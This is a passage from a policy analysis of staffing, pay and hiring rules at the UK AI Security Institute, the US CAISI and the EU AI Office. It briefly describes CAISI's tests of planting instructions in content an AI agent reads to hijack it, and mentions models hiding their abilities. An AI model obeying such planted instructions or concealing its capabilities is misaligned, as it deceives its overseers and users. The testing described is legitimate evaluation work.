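An experiment in Mexico gives the clearest evidence that higher public pay attracts better candidates. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a federal programme recruiting development workers for poor municipalities. The programme randomly assigned recruitment sites to advertise a monthly wage of either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos. The higher wage attracted applicants with higher IQ scores and higher previous earnings, and they were no less motivated by public service. It also raised the share of job offers that candidates accepted by about 15 percentage points.

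This counts against the worry that higher pay would fill a public body with people who only want the money. It is much weaker evidence about how many evaluators a pay rise would attract, because both of the programme's wages were competitive by local standards. A government that raised an evaluator's salary by the same proportion, from £95,000 to £127,000, would still pay far less than the developers.

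Regulators are a closer comparison, but their experience is harder to interpret. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, was losing lawyers and accountants to better-paid jobs in the late 1990s. *SEC Operations* (2002), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, found that about a third of the agency's staff left between 1998 and 2000. In January 2002 Congress allowed the SEC to leave the General Schedule and match the salaries of the federal banking regulators, which already paid more.

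Comparing departures before and after 2002 is not enough to isolate the effect of pay. The stock market had fallen sharply, so private firms were hiring fewer people. The recent accounting scandal at Enron had also brought the SEC a larger budget and probably made its work more attractive. A convincing study would need a comparison group, such as lawyers and accountants at agencies that stayed on the General Schedule.

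The 21st Century Cures Act gave a similar exemption in December 2016 to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices. The FDA can now pay scientific and technical experts as much as the President's salary, $400,000. The Act also lets it skip the competitive hiring process for these posts, so any improvement in recruitment could be due to faster hiring as much as to higher pay.

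Congress could give CAISI the same exemption. A ceiling of $400,000 would be about twice CAISI's current top salary and close to the top of the companies' main salary range in Europe. It would still be less than a third of what Anthropic spends on its average employee, including shares.

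## How the UK AI Security Institute hires

The sceptic's third premise is that governments cannot hire or keep enough people with technical depth. UK AISI is the strongest public counterexample. Its top salary is less than half the top of developers' salary range in Europe, yet by June 2026 it reported more than 100 technical staff. It hired them under a law that makes it hard for any British government body to hire quickly.

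The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit, after fair and open competition. A department advertises the post and its criteria, assesses candidates against them and makes offers in order of merit. An independent regulator, the Civil Service Commission, checks that departments comply. One of its commissioners also chairs most external competitions for directors, from planning to the final report (Civil Service Commission, 2025). The rules stop ministers and managers from giving public jobs to their friends, but such a competition can easily take months.

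The AI researchers UK AISI wanted to hire normally go from application to onboarding in one week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). A candidate with an offer from a developer has little reason to wait months for a lower one from the Institute.

### The exception to open competition

Section 12 of the 2010 Act lets the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition where the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission has defined ten exceptions, and UK AISI uses the one for temporary appointments. Departments can make most temporary appointments of up to two years without the Commission's approval, but they need it in advance if the person will earn at least a director's minimum salary, which was roughly £100,000 in 2025, whatever their grade.

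Few civil servants outside the senior grades earn that much, but engineers at UK AISI can because of the technical talent allowance. The regulator therefore had to approve many of the institute's offers.

The institute took this problem to the Commission in 2024. Its parent department at the time, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), argued in a business case that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills. The institute gave candidates several technical and behavioural interviews to reduce the risks of skipping a competition.

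The Commission then piloted a "class approval", which gives a department permission for a set number of appointments of a certain kind before it knows whom it will appoint. The Commission set conditions on the types of role and on how the institute assessed candidates. The institute reported regularly on the appointments it made, and the Commission expanded the pilot and raised the number of exceptions DSIT could make. As a further safeguard, the Commission publishes the exceptions it approves at director level and above. It has since used the same approach with other organisations.

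A class approval lets the institute make an offer as soon as it has chosen someone, but choosing still takes time. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, applicants submit a CV and a short written statement, complete one or two skills assessments, such as a take-home coding test, and have two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leaders. All this would be difficult to fit into a week, and the Commission gives no figure for how long the institute now takes. Recruits from abroad may also need a visa, which the institute sponsors. It can hire people of almost any nationality for its technical posts, but its other posts are subject to the civil service's nationality rules. Since few people anywhere can do this work, recruiting worldwide may help the institute as much as the exception does.

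### Fifteen appointments in seven months

The best public count of these appointments is the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025). Pay Band 2 is director level. It lists 15 temporary appointments at UK AISI between early April and late October 2025, each for 24 months. Eight are in research or testing, including the heads of testing and alignment (making AI systems behave as their designers intend), two research engineers and a senior research scientist. The other seven are four software engineers or engineering managers, a chief information security officer, a programme manager and a technical engagement lead.

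The same list has 18 appointments at other public bodies, all secondments, mostly of lawyers to the competition regulator for five to eight months. UK AISI was therefore the only organisation on the list that used a class approval to employ people outright. The whole civil service made 49 requests for temporary appointments or extensions at this level in the year to March 2025, according to the Commission's annual report. That count may not match the list exactly, because one class approval covers several people.

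The institute hired more than 15 people without a competition, since the list omits anyone whose name the government withheld and anyone who earned less than a director, such as a level 4 recruit on £95,000. DSIT could appoint those people on its own authority and was already doing so in 2024. In its *Response* to a request for information, DSIT explained that many of its recent exceptions were technical staff on short-term appointments at the institute.

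The first of the 15 appointments will expire in April 2027 unless the Commission agrees to extend it, as it usually does. In 2024–25 it refused two of 49 requests to extend appointments at director level or above, and four of 233 requests to keep people in lower-paid posts for more than two years. A temporary recruit can also become permanent if the Commission approves the department's method of assessing merit. So the two-year limit makes staff less secure, but it doesn't force the institute to lose people it wants to keep.

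### From a taskforce to more than 100 technical staff

UK AISI began in 2023 as a government taskforce and recruited well-known people first. According to the institute's posts, by September 2023 it had recruited professors from Cambridge and Oxford and had an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI. Leaders from OpenAI joined by the end of October. In February 2024 the institute announced that it had recruited an Oxford professor and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and became research director (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher*, 2024). In May it appointed Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, as chief technology officer. It also opened an office in San Francisco that month, partly to hire more people.

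The number of staff then rose quickly. The institute reported 23 new researchers in February 2024 and more than 30 researchers in total in May 2024, and its *About* page listed more than 100 technical staff in June 2026. One of its web pages still gave the figure as "over 30" in 2026, about a third of the newer number. Since May 2024 the institute has grown by about three people a month. These are the institute's own figures, and "technical staff" may be a broader category than "researchers".

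UK AISI's total is within the range that Stein and colleagues' estimates imply for examining ten models a year, but many of its technical staff don't test models for developers. Some research how to align and control AI systems, or how AI might influence people's opinions. Others may build software or manage programmes, like nearly half of the 15 recruits on the Commission's list. If the same proportion held across the institute, it would have somewhat more than 50 researchers and testers. That would refute premise 3 if "enough" staff means enough to examine a few models a year, but not if it means enough to test every important model for every serious risk.

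A shortage of suitable candidates, or of managers to supervise them, probably limited the institute's growth, rather than a lack of money. According to the *About* page, it receives £66 million a year and priority access to computing facilities that cost more than £1.5 billion. Paying 100 people its top salary would take just over a fifth of the budget. It also has to pay for grants, outside experts and its policy and operations staff, but it could probably have employed dozens more evaluators at its current salaries.

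In late November 2026, the institute's *Careers* page listed no open technical roles, two months after the institute had advertised for researchers to test safeguards against misuse. It may have filled its posts or paused hiring. The number of applicants per post and the share of offers accepted would help to distinguish the two.

### Departures

The institute's leadership has changed almost completely since the summer of 2025. The table shows what four of its former leaders did next.

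| Leader | Post at the institute | Previous employer | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Ilott | Founding director | Prime Minister's office | Interim director general for AI at DSIT, from August 2025 |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | GCHQ | GCHQ, from August 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist | Google DeepMind | Founder of a non-profit for alignment research |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | OpenAI | Vice-chair of the institute and part-time fellow at Stanford, from the end of September 2026 |

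Ilott was promoted within government, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, and his new post included responsibility for the institute. Beaumont returned to his old employer after about a year. Leung stepped down because of "personal circumstances", according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that he was leaving to move back to the San Francisco area for family reasons and would continue to advise the institute. The institute now lists Yarin Gal as a former research director.

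None of the four leaders in the table left for a frontier developer, although Irving and Leung could surely have earned far more at one. This is evidence against a simple version of the sceptic's argument, that the pay gap draws away anyone good. But leaders may be unusually committed to public work and may already have made money at a developer, so the institute's engineers are a better test. If a third of them left for developers within two years, the institute would spend much of its effort replacing them, and the table wouldn't show it.

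Matt Clifford, who as a government adviser helped to build the 2023 taskforce that became the institute, took a job at Anthropic and then resigned as chair of ARIA, a government research funding agency, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Nobody has alleged that he did anything improper, but his move suggests that developers hire people for their knowledge of government as well as for their engineering skills.

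A critic could also argue that the institute relies too heavily on a few senior people. From August 2025, Leung split her time between being the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Little more than a year later, she, the chief scientist and the interim director had all left their full-time posts.

The institute can reply that it has kept people who know it well. Its new director, Henry de Zoete, led its creation when he was the Prime Minister's AI adviser, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported his appointment alongside that of Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer. Burnikell has been at the institute since the taskforce and, according to his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*, has led its research and evaluation teams.

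This reply is convincing about the institute's management but less so about its science. De Zoete's career has been in government and business, and Burnikell's in government. Burnikell has spent three years working with evaluators, so he may well have what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise. Irving's job, advising most of the institute's research teams and judging which technical bets were worth making, requires contributory expertise too. Irving said the institute had a "deep bench" of talented staff, but he also appealed to experienced research directors to take over his job.

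### Fairness

Skipping open competition denies other people who might have wanted the job a fair chance at it. The exception for temporary appointments can also be abused, because it isn't limited to scientists. Papers that DSIT released show that it used the exception to fill a director general's post in 2024. Appointments across government that summer attracted enough attention for the Commission to review those that departments had made on their own authority. It was largely satisfied, but found that departments occasionally failed to justify an appointment or its length.

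The Commission doesn't seem strict about the requests it receives. In 2024–25 it considered 126 requests for new appointments at director level or above, rejecting none and approving 12 only in part. This may be because it encourages departments to consult it early, so that they drop or improve weak requests before submitting them.

The better defence of UK AISI is its own hiring process. The institute advertises technical posts publicly, with the salaries and the skills required, so strangers can apply. It sets coding tests and technical interviews, which are harder to rig in favour of a friend than an interview about leadership. In practice, the exception lets it hire a good candidate immediately, without waiting to rank everyone else who might apply.

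DSIT's original business case will become harder to repeat, however. It relied on the urgent need to set up a new team, and the Commission describes exceptions as a way to get specialist skills "for a fixed period". The institute is now three years old, and ministers intend it to last. It will still need a quick way to hire, because AI researchers will still expect the process to take a week. But a government that needs the same exception every year for a permanent body should probably change the rule for that type of job.

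### The end of the department that made the case

UK AISI's exceptions came from an agreement between the Commission and DSIT. On 22 July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, and Clifford called the decision to spread DSIT's work across government "a big mistake", according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Downing Street replied that the change would make technology part of economic policy. Hogarth's warning probably applies more strongly to his own staff, who can find other jobs more easily than most officials.

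DSIT had problems too. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) quotes Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, a think tank, who listed "low morale" and "perpetual restructuring" among them. The Cabinet Office is closer to the Prime Minister, who has since promised the institute more money. The institute continued to advertise technical posts in August and September.

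The institute's hiring rules may be more vulnerable than its funding. The Commission grants class approvals to departments, so the Cabinet Office presumably needs its own or a transfer of DSIT's. When the Commission audited recruitment in 2024–25, it rated DSIT "fair" and the Cabinet Office lower, at "needs improvement". The Commission gives departments more freedom in return for good reporting, so it might reasonably be more cautious with the Cabinet Office.

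Irving wrote that friction with the rest of government had decreased during his time at the institute, because people who use their freedom to get results tend to receive more of it. That is plausible while the same officials and ministers are in charge, but a new minister or regulator could end the institute's arrangement without passing a law. In the United States, Congress gave the SEC and the FDA their exemptions, and only an Act of Congress could remove them.

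### Copying the model

Another country could copy the procedure fairly easily. It would need a legal exception to its normal hiring rules, someone with the authority to approve a batch of appointments in advance, and a way to pay engineers more than other officials of the same grade. Most governments already make exceptions for urgent or specialist jobs. The Commission also uses class approvals elsewhere in Britain, which suggests that the method isn't specific to AI.

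The attractions of the job are harder to copy. UK AISI can offer recruits early access to models because several developers agreed to provide it, and a new institute elsewhere might have to wait years for similar access. London also has many AI researchers because Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, yet UK AISI still opened an office in San Francisco. A country without a major AI company would have to persuade most of its recruits to move.

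A new institute would also have to recruit someone like Irving. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving says he joined mainly because coordination on AI is important and gets too few resources, a reason that should apply in many countries. But when he left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. He later called this "a bad take", having found far more scope for independent research than he expected. Other researchers at developers probably make the same mistake, so a new institute needs a few respected scientists early on to show them that they can do independent research there.

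Countries that copied Britain would compete with it for the same people. If only 300 qualified people in the world would accept public pay, three institutes with 100 evaluators each would employ all of them. A smaller country might do better to share the work. UK AISI has already run joint tests of AI agents with institutes in other countries, and a government with five good evaluators could contribute to such tests.

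## Hiring at the US testing centre and the EU AI Office

UK AISI has had plenty of money and a quick way round the normal hiring rules. CAISI has had neither, and the EU AI Office recruits under the European Commission's ordinary rules. If CAISI and the AI Office are short of staff mainly because they pay badly, Britain is an exception and the sceptic's third premise is a fair generalisation. If they are short of staff for other reasons, the premise may still be true of them, but it does not follow from the pay gap, and a government could solve much of the problem without matching developers' salaries.

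### CAISI's first two years

CAISI hired well in its first months, recruiting Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, as head of AI safety. *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, a commentary from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, cited his appointment as an example for the EU to follow. By then the AI Office had existed for more than 100 days without filling its two main scientific posts.

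A year later the American staff nearly lost their jobs. In February 2025 Fortune (2025) relayed reports that the Trump administration was about to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The administration was targeting people still on probation, which usually lasts for the first year of a federal job. Probationers are easier to dismiss than established staff, so such cuts fall hardest on new units like the institute, which had done most of its hiring in the previous year.

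Fortune described the institute as "effectively done for", but it survived and kept or found people who could do demanding work. In a March presentation to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) said that CAISI had built a replica of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files. The centre used it to test whether an attacker can take control of an AI agent by planting instructions in what the agent reads. It had also built a system that automatically searches for attacks on a model and measures how much effort a successful attack takes. This work requires more than interactional expertise. But the presentation ended with questions for the committee, including how NIST could speed up the "recruitment of talented AI researchers".

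### Applying for a job at CAISI

The centre had begun a recruitment drive three months earlier. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, from December 2025, described the centre as "a startup within government" and invited engineers, AI researchers, cyber experts and biologists to fill in a short form. Applicants could join as federal employees or guest researchers, or through a non-profit.

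The form was not a job application, so candidates for the AI research scientist post that CAISI was advertising that month had to apply separately through USAJOBS, the federal government's recruitment site, where the job's official title was "IT Specialist (AI)". The vacancy was open from 4 to 29 December. NIST dated its announcement 19 December, so a candidate who learned of the job there had ten days to apply, including Christmas.

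NIST limited résumés to two pages and warned that nobody would read a third. To get credit for a previous job, applicants had to state the months and number of hours they had worked. An AI researcher's usual CV, with a long list of publications and no record of hours, would have met neither requirement. These rules presumably help personnel officers compare many applicants for ordinary IT jobs, but they are a poor way to find the few people who can tell a weak model from one that is hiding its ability. UK AISI's coding tests are probably a better way.

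The successful candidate had to be a US citizen and work in Washington or San Francisco. CAISI's staff work in person, though the centre may make other arrangements for people who aren't employees.

In March 2026 the centre was still inviting experts to come forward, according to Kristen Smith (2026), in *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. By 30 September, the centre's careers page listed all six of its teams as "not hiring at this time". The only remaining way to join was a National Academies research associateship, which had application rounds in February and August and in which only one of the six teams took part.

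The centre may have had no open technical roles because it had filled its posts or was waiting for a new director. It may also have been short of money, since 30 September is the last day of the federal financial year. UK AISI had no open technical roles two months later either, but it already had more than 100 technical staff.

### Three heads in four months

CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026. Collin Burns became director in April and lost the job within days. The Associated Press reports that the administration fired him, while MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that it asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, replaced him and resigned in July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. The Commerce Department gave no reason for Fall's departure,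 according to CyberScoop, and named NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as acting head. Morris's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* reported that Raman would serve until the department chose a permanent successor. In November it still had not chosen one.

Burns's removal matters most for its effect on recruiting from developers. The White House may have objected to the conflict of interest in having a former Anthropic employee test Anthropic's models. That worry is reasonable, but governments can usually manage such conflicts without barring the person from the job. If past employment at a developer is enough to disqualify someone, CAISI has ruled out most people with technical depth. UK AISI could not have hired its chief scientist or chief technology officer under such a rule.

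Alternatively, the White House may have objected to Anthropic in particular. People from OpenAI or Google would then be acceptable for now, but their former employer could also fall out of favour. In either case, a researcher who leaves a developer for CAISI risks losing the new job soon after giving up unvested shares. That risk is probably smaller for an engineer than for a director, whose appointment attracts far more political attention.

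Recruits also could not be sure who would be in charge. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report from October, relays a story in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to manage the centre jointly with him. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions.

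The move could help recruitment if it brought CAISI more influence and money, as some people told the Associated Press it might. But critics feared that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings. A scientist who joins to tell the public what a model can do has reason to share that fear, especially since the centre has stopped publishing its reports. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that Congress should write the centre into law, which would give it some protection from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish.

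### Ten million dollars a year

CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press gives the same figure and says this is about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Some sources give $55 million for 2026. If these two reports are right, that can't be CAISI's allocation, and it probably covers AI work across NIST, whose Information Technology Laboratory runs a separate programme of AI evaluations.

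The $100 million figure comes from a proposal to increase the funding in H.R. 9363, a bill that would establish CAISI in law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, offered the increase as an amendment when the House science committee considered the bill in June 2026, then withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. The committee approved the bill unanimously. A month later Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told Obernolte that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". He said that government finds it hard to recruit people who could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted them to come for "tours of duty".

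In November the Associated Press still reported the centre's allocation as $10 million a year, so the larger sum had not arrived. If the House and Senate don't both pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a sponsor will have to reintroduce it. The terms FedScoop reports include no special hiring powers. To free CAISI from the federal salary cap or from USAJOBS, Congress would need to add an exemption like those it gave the SEC and the FDA.

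CAISI's careers page describes its teams as small and gives no headcount, but its budget limits how many people it can employ. The December 2025 job advertisement offered salaries from $120,579 to $195,200. If benefits and payroll taxes add a third to those salaries, $10 million a year would pay for about 60 people at the bottom of the range or 40 at the top, with nothing left for computing, travel or contractors. The actual number of federal employees is probably lower. Guest researchers paid by others and specialists on loan from other agencies would add to the staff. CAISI also leads a task force that includes experts from the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy.

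Even if all 40 were evaluators, they would barely reach the bottom of the staffing range implied by Stein and colleagues' estimates for examining ten models a year. CAISI also writes guidelines, briefs officials and assesses foreign models.

The shortage affects more than testing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that officials seldom get briefings on what frontier models can do because the government lacks the experts to give them. Nobody has the resources to find out, for example, whether AI systems already running on sensitive government networks have flaws an attacker could exploit.

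### The AI Office reaches its planned size two years late

The Commission announced in May 2024 that the AI Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Half a year later the office had about 85. The table gives later counts.

| Date | Whole office | Staff who handle the AI Act or frontier models |
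|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | about 85 | about 30 on the AI Act |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | – |
| Mid-2026 | more than 140 | more than 40 in the AI safety unit |
| Summer 2026, as enforcement began | about 145 | 35 to 37 on the most capable models |
| Late September 2026 | – | about 40 in the AI safety unit |

The first row comes from Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who was arguing for more staff, and the second from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The third contains the Commission's own figures, which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave in a reply to another member, as reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The counts at the start of enforcement differ slightly. Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* gives 36, while tportal's *Bruxelles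 povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which draws on Politico, gives 37. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* cites a researcher's estimate of about 35 and a Commission official's total of 145. The last row is a New York Times figure reported in Uuk's (2026) *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The unit may have lost a few people over the summer, or the sources may have counted different groups.

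Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". That makes at least 20 people, but a background in cybersecurity isn't the same as expertise in evaluating models. The unit has hired some people with relevant experience. Jan Brauner came from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI. Möller's appointment shows that a public supervisor with conflict-of-interest rules can still hire from a company it supervises.

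Based on estimates from Stein and colleagues' experts, judging the tests on ten models a year would take 3 to 17 people, which the safety unit could probably supply if its staff did little else. Running the tests for ten models would take roughly 33 to 333 people, and the unit has enough staff only for the very bottom of that range. The office may therefore have enough people to judge developers' evidence, but almost certainly not enough to produce its own for every important model. It already buys some of this work from outside.

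Others want a much larger staff. Voss asked for more than 200 people on the AI Act. The researcher Dagens PS cites said more than 150 people were needed for frontier models, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 by 2030. These figures are closer to the middle of the range the experts gave for running tests, so the disagreement is partly about how much testing the office should do itself.

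### Posts without a head, and a call for forty more

The safety unit had no permanent head for its first eighteen months. In December 2025 the news service MLex reported that the Commission had chosen Matthieu Delescluse, an official with two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025). According to tportal, Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. He could do the job well with a strong scientist alongside him, as Burnikell and de Zoete could at UK AISI. But a year after applications closed, the office still had no lead scientific adviser.

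Most of the vacancies for 2027 are at lower levels. In November 2025 the office was planning to hire another 53 people, partly to centralise enforcement of the AI Act, according to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. The call for candidates followed in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists about 40 posts, mostly in the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance. It doesn't give separate numbers for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, so the office could hire far fewer than 40 new evaluators.

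Successful candidates will be contract agents with a first contract of one year, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. They must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a multiple-choice test that the EU sets for contract staff in general. The call describes the technical work well. Specialists would build and run evaluations of general-purpose models and investigate possible breaches of the Act. The Commission wants people with experience of training large models, testing their safeguards or studying their internals.

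Candidates had to register in the EU's recruitment database and send a separate form by 8 September 2026. The Commission stores the forms and searches them each time a post becomes vacant. It may invite the best matches to an interview, the multiple-choice test or both, but neither commits it to making an offer. Since it expects to fill the posts during 2027, a good candidate who applied on time could wait more than a year for an answer. The Commission has also reserved the right to delay or cancel the recruitment, depending on the EU's 2027 budget and its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

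Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, told Transformer that some candidates for the AI Office had taken other jobs while they waited.

### Since enforcement began

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its new powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set went to the developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data.

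A small staff can send many letters. The second set of letters mostly needs lawyers, who can check a company's website for a published summary. The first set needs someone who can judge from a company's answer whether its outside evaluations were any good. If an answer is inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself, but that requires the kind of staff it has fewest of. The work has grown faster than the staff because the new posts don't start until 2027.

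The office can get some help from within the EU. Virkkunen mentioned the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to which Anthropic has offered access to its Mythos model. But two years after his first complaint, Voss still thought enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk's newsletter. The newsletter summarises a New York Times report that limits on staff and budget have held enforcement back.

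### Pay, rules, budgets and politics

The three public bodies don't differ in staff in the way their pay would suggest.

| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top salary for technical staff | about $189,000 | $195,200 | $109,000, or about $126,000 with the expatriation allowance |
| Budget | about $86 million a year | $10 million a year | about $55 million |
| Staff | more than 100 technical | 40 to 60 at most on its budget | about 40 in the safety unit |
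| Who can apply for technical posts | almost any nationality | US citizens | EU citizens |

The figure for the AI Office's budget comes from the Centre for Future Generations, and Transformer reported it in 2025. The budget covers far more than frontier models.

CAISI's top salary is slightly higher than UK AISI's, but its budget could not pay for half as many people at that salary. The comparison makes CAISI's pay look a little more competitive than it is, because American developers probably pay more than European ones and San Francisco is expensive. Even if every good evaluator in America agreed to work for $195,200, CAISI's budget could not pay for 100 of them. A larger budget also wouldn't protect recruits from disputes between the White House and their former employers.

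Pay explains more of the hiring difficulty at the AI Office. At least two of its staff moved to UK AISI in 2025, according to Transformer. UK AISI's top salary is about one and a half times the AI Office's, even with the EU expatriation allowance included. Low pay and slow hiring also make each other worse, because candidates with better offers are the least likely to wait. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" in AI.

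The other obstacles have little to do with money. Only EU citizens can apply. There is also pressure to balance nationalities, which András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, described as a political preference because he doubted that any formal rule required it. Specialists from EU countries often prefer London or Paris to Brussels. The office took two years to reach the size the Commission had planned for its first day. Pay and these obstacles probably account for much of the delay, but they don't explain why the Commission planned so few posts for frontier models, which was a choice about budgets and priorities.

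Unfilled posts are better evidence that a government can't hire than a lack of posts, which suggests it hasn't tried. The AI Office's record therefore gives some support to the view that governments can't hire, and CAISI's gives much less. CAISI probably did have some trouble finding people, since NIST was looking for ways to recruit faster in March 2026, but by September CAISI was offering no jobs.

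The sceptic might reply that public supervisors will be short of skilled staff whatever they pay if a president can remove a director within days or a parliament can leave a testing centre on $10 million a year. That is a good argument against relying on CAISI as it stood in late 2026, but a weaker one about governments in general, because UK AISI has recruited far more technical staff with a top salary no higher than CAISI's. The AI Office's 40 posts should provide better evidence during 2027. If the Commission funds them and the technology specialists turn down its offers, low pay will be the most likely reason. If the posts fill slowly because candidates in the database have already taken other jobs, the Commission could fix that without raising salaries.

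## Term appointments, secondments and permanent posts

According to the sceptic's fifth premise, permanence is one of the things that public staff have and private auditors lack. The idea is based on the traditional civil servant, who joins young, is hard to dismiss and stays until retirement. Few evaluators at the three public bodies work on those terms. UK AISI and the AI Office hire many of theirs on fixed-term contracts, and the President's science adviser favours short stints at CAISI.

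Short contracts may attract people who would never take a permanent post, but they may also leave a supervisor with nobody who remembers what a developer promised three years ago. They also make staff's next jobs matter more, because the most likely employer of a former evaluator is a company whose models that person has tested.

### Who employs, who pays and for how long

| Route | Employer | Who pays | Length | Outside ties |
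|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent post | Supervisor | Supervisor | No end date | None that conflict with the work |
| Term appointment | Supervisor | Supervisor | UK AISI: usually 2 years. US: 1 to 4 years, or up to 10 in science and technology. AI Office: 1 year, extendable to 6 | None that conflict with the work |
| Secondment | Home organisation | Either, by agreement | By agreement | Right to return |
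| Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment (US) | Usually the home university, state government or non-profit | Either or both | 2 years, extendable to 4 | Job at the home institution |
| Special government employee (US) | Supervisor | Supervisor, or nobody | At most 130 days in any 365 | May keep another job and its salary |
| Guest researcher (US) | Home organisation | Usually the home organisation | By agreement | Job at the home organisation |
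| Fellowship | Varies | Usually a foundation or scholarly body | Usually 1 to 2 years | Varies |
| US Tech Force | Federal agency | Federal agency | 2 years | Some managers are on leave from a company and keep its shares |

eCFR's *Temporary and Term Employment*, the online text of the federal rules, gives agencies a general power to hire someone for more than one year and up to four. In 2022 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, allowed terms of up to ten years for posts in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. It argued in the Federal Register that this work comes in projects, that people in these fields change employers more often, and that agencies could use their own staff for long projects where they now use contractors. An agency has to choose between the two limits at the start. The Department of the Interior tells its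 managers that they can't turn a four-year appointment into a ten-year one without making a new appointment. So CAISI could hire an evaluator for ten years, which is hardly temporary in a field this young.

UK AISI's two-year limit comes from its use of exceptions to open competition. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, also advertised a two-year post in June 2026, for a researcher to study how AI changes cyberattacks.

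Companies can't lend staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but CAISI could use the Act to borrow a machine-learning professor from a university, or perhaps a researcher from a non-profit auditor that met the Act's conditions. A special government employee can come from anywhere, including a company. Elon Musk had this status in early 2025 while he ran xAI, a frontier developer. The 130-day limit is about half a working year, so the status suits advisers better than people who have to run a test from start to finish. Guest researchers work in CAISI's offices without becoming federal employees, so the ordinary federal ethics laws mostly don't apply to them, and CAISI has to rely on the agreement it signs with them.

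OPM launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to hire about 1,000 technologists. The scheme pays $135,000 to $195,000 a year, according to Axios' *Trump turns to Big Tech for AI government workforce* (2025). LawAI's *US Tech Force* notes that an earlier federal drive for AI specialists hired around 250 people in a year, and that the new one aims mainly at people early in their careers. The government needed the recruits partly because it had just lost many other employees. About 322,000 left between January and November 2025, according to Nextgov's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026).

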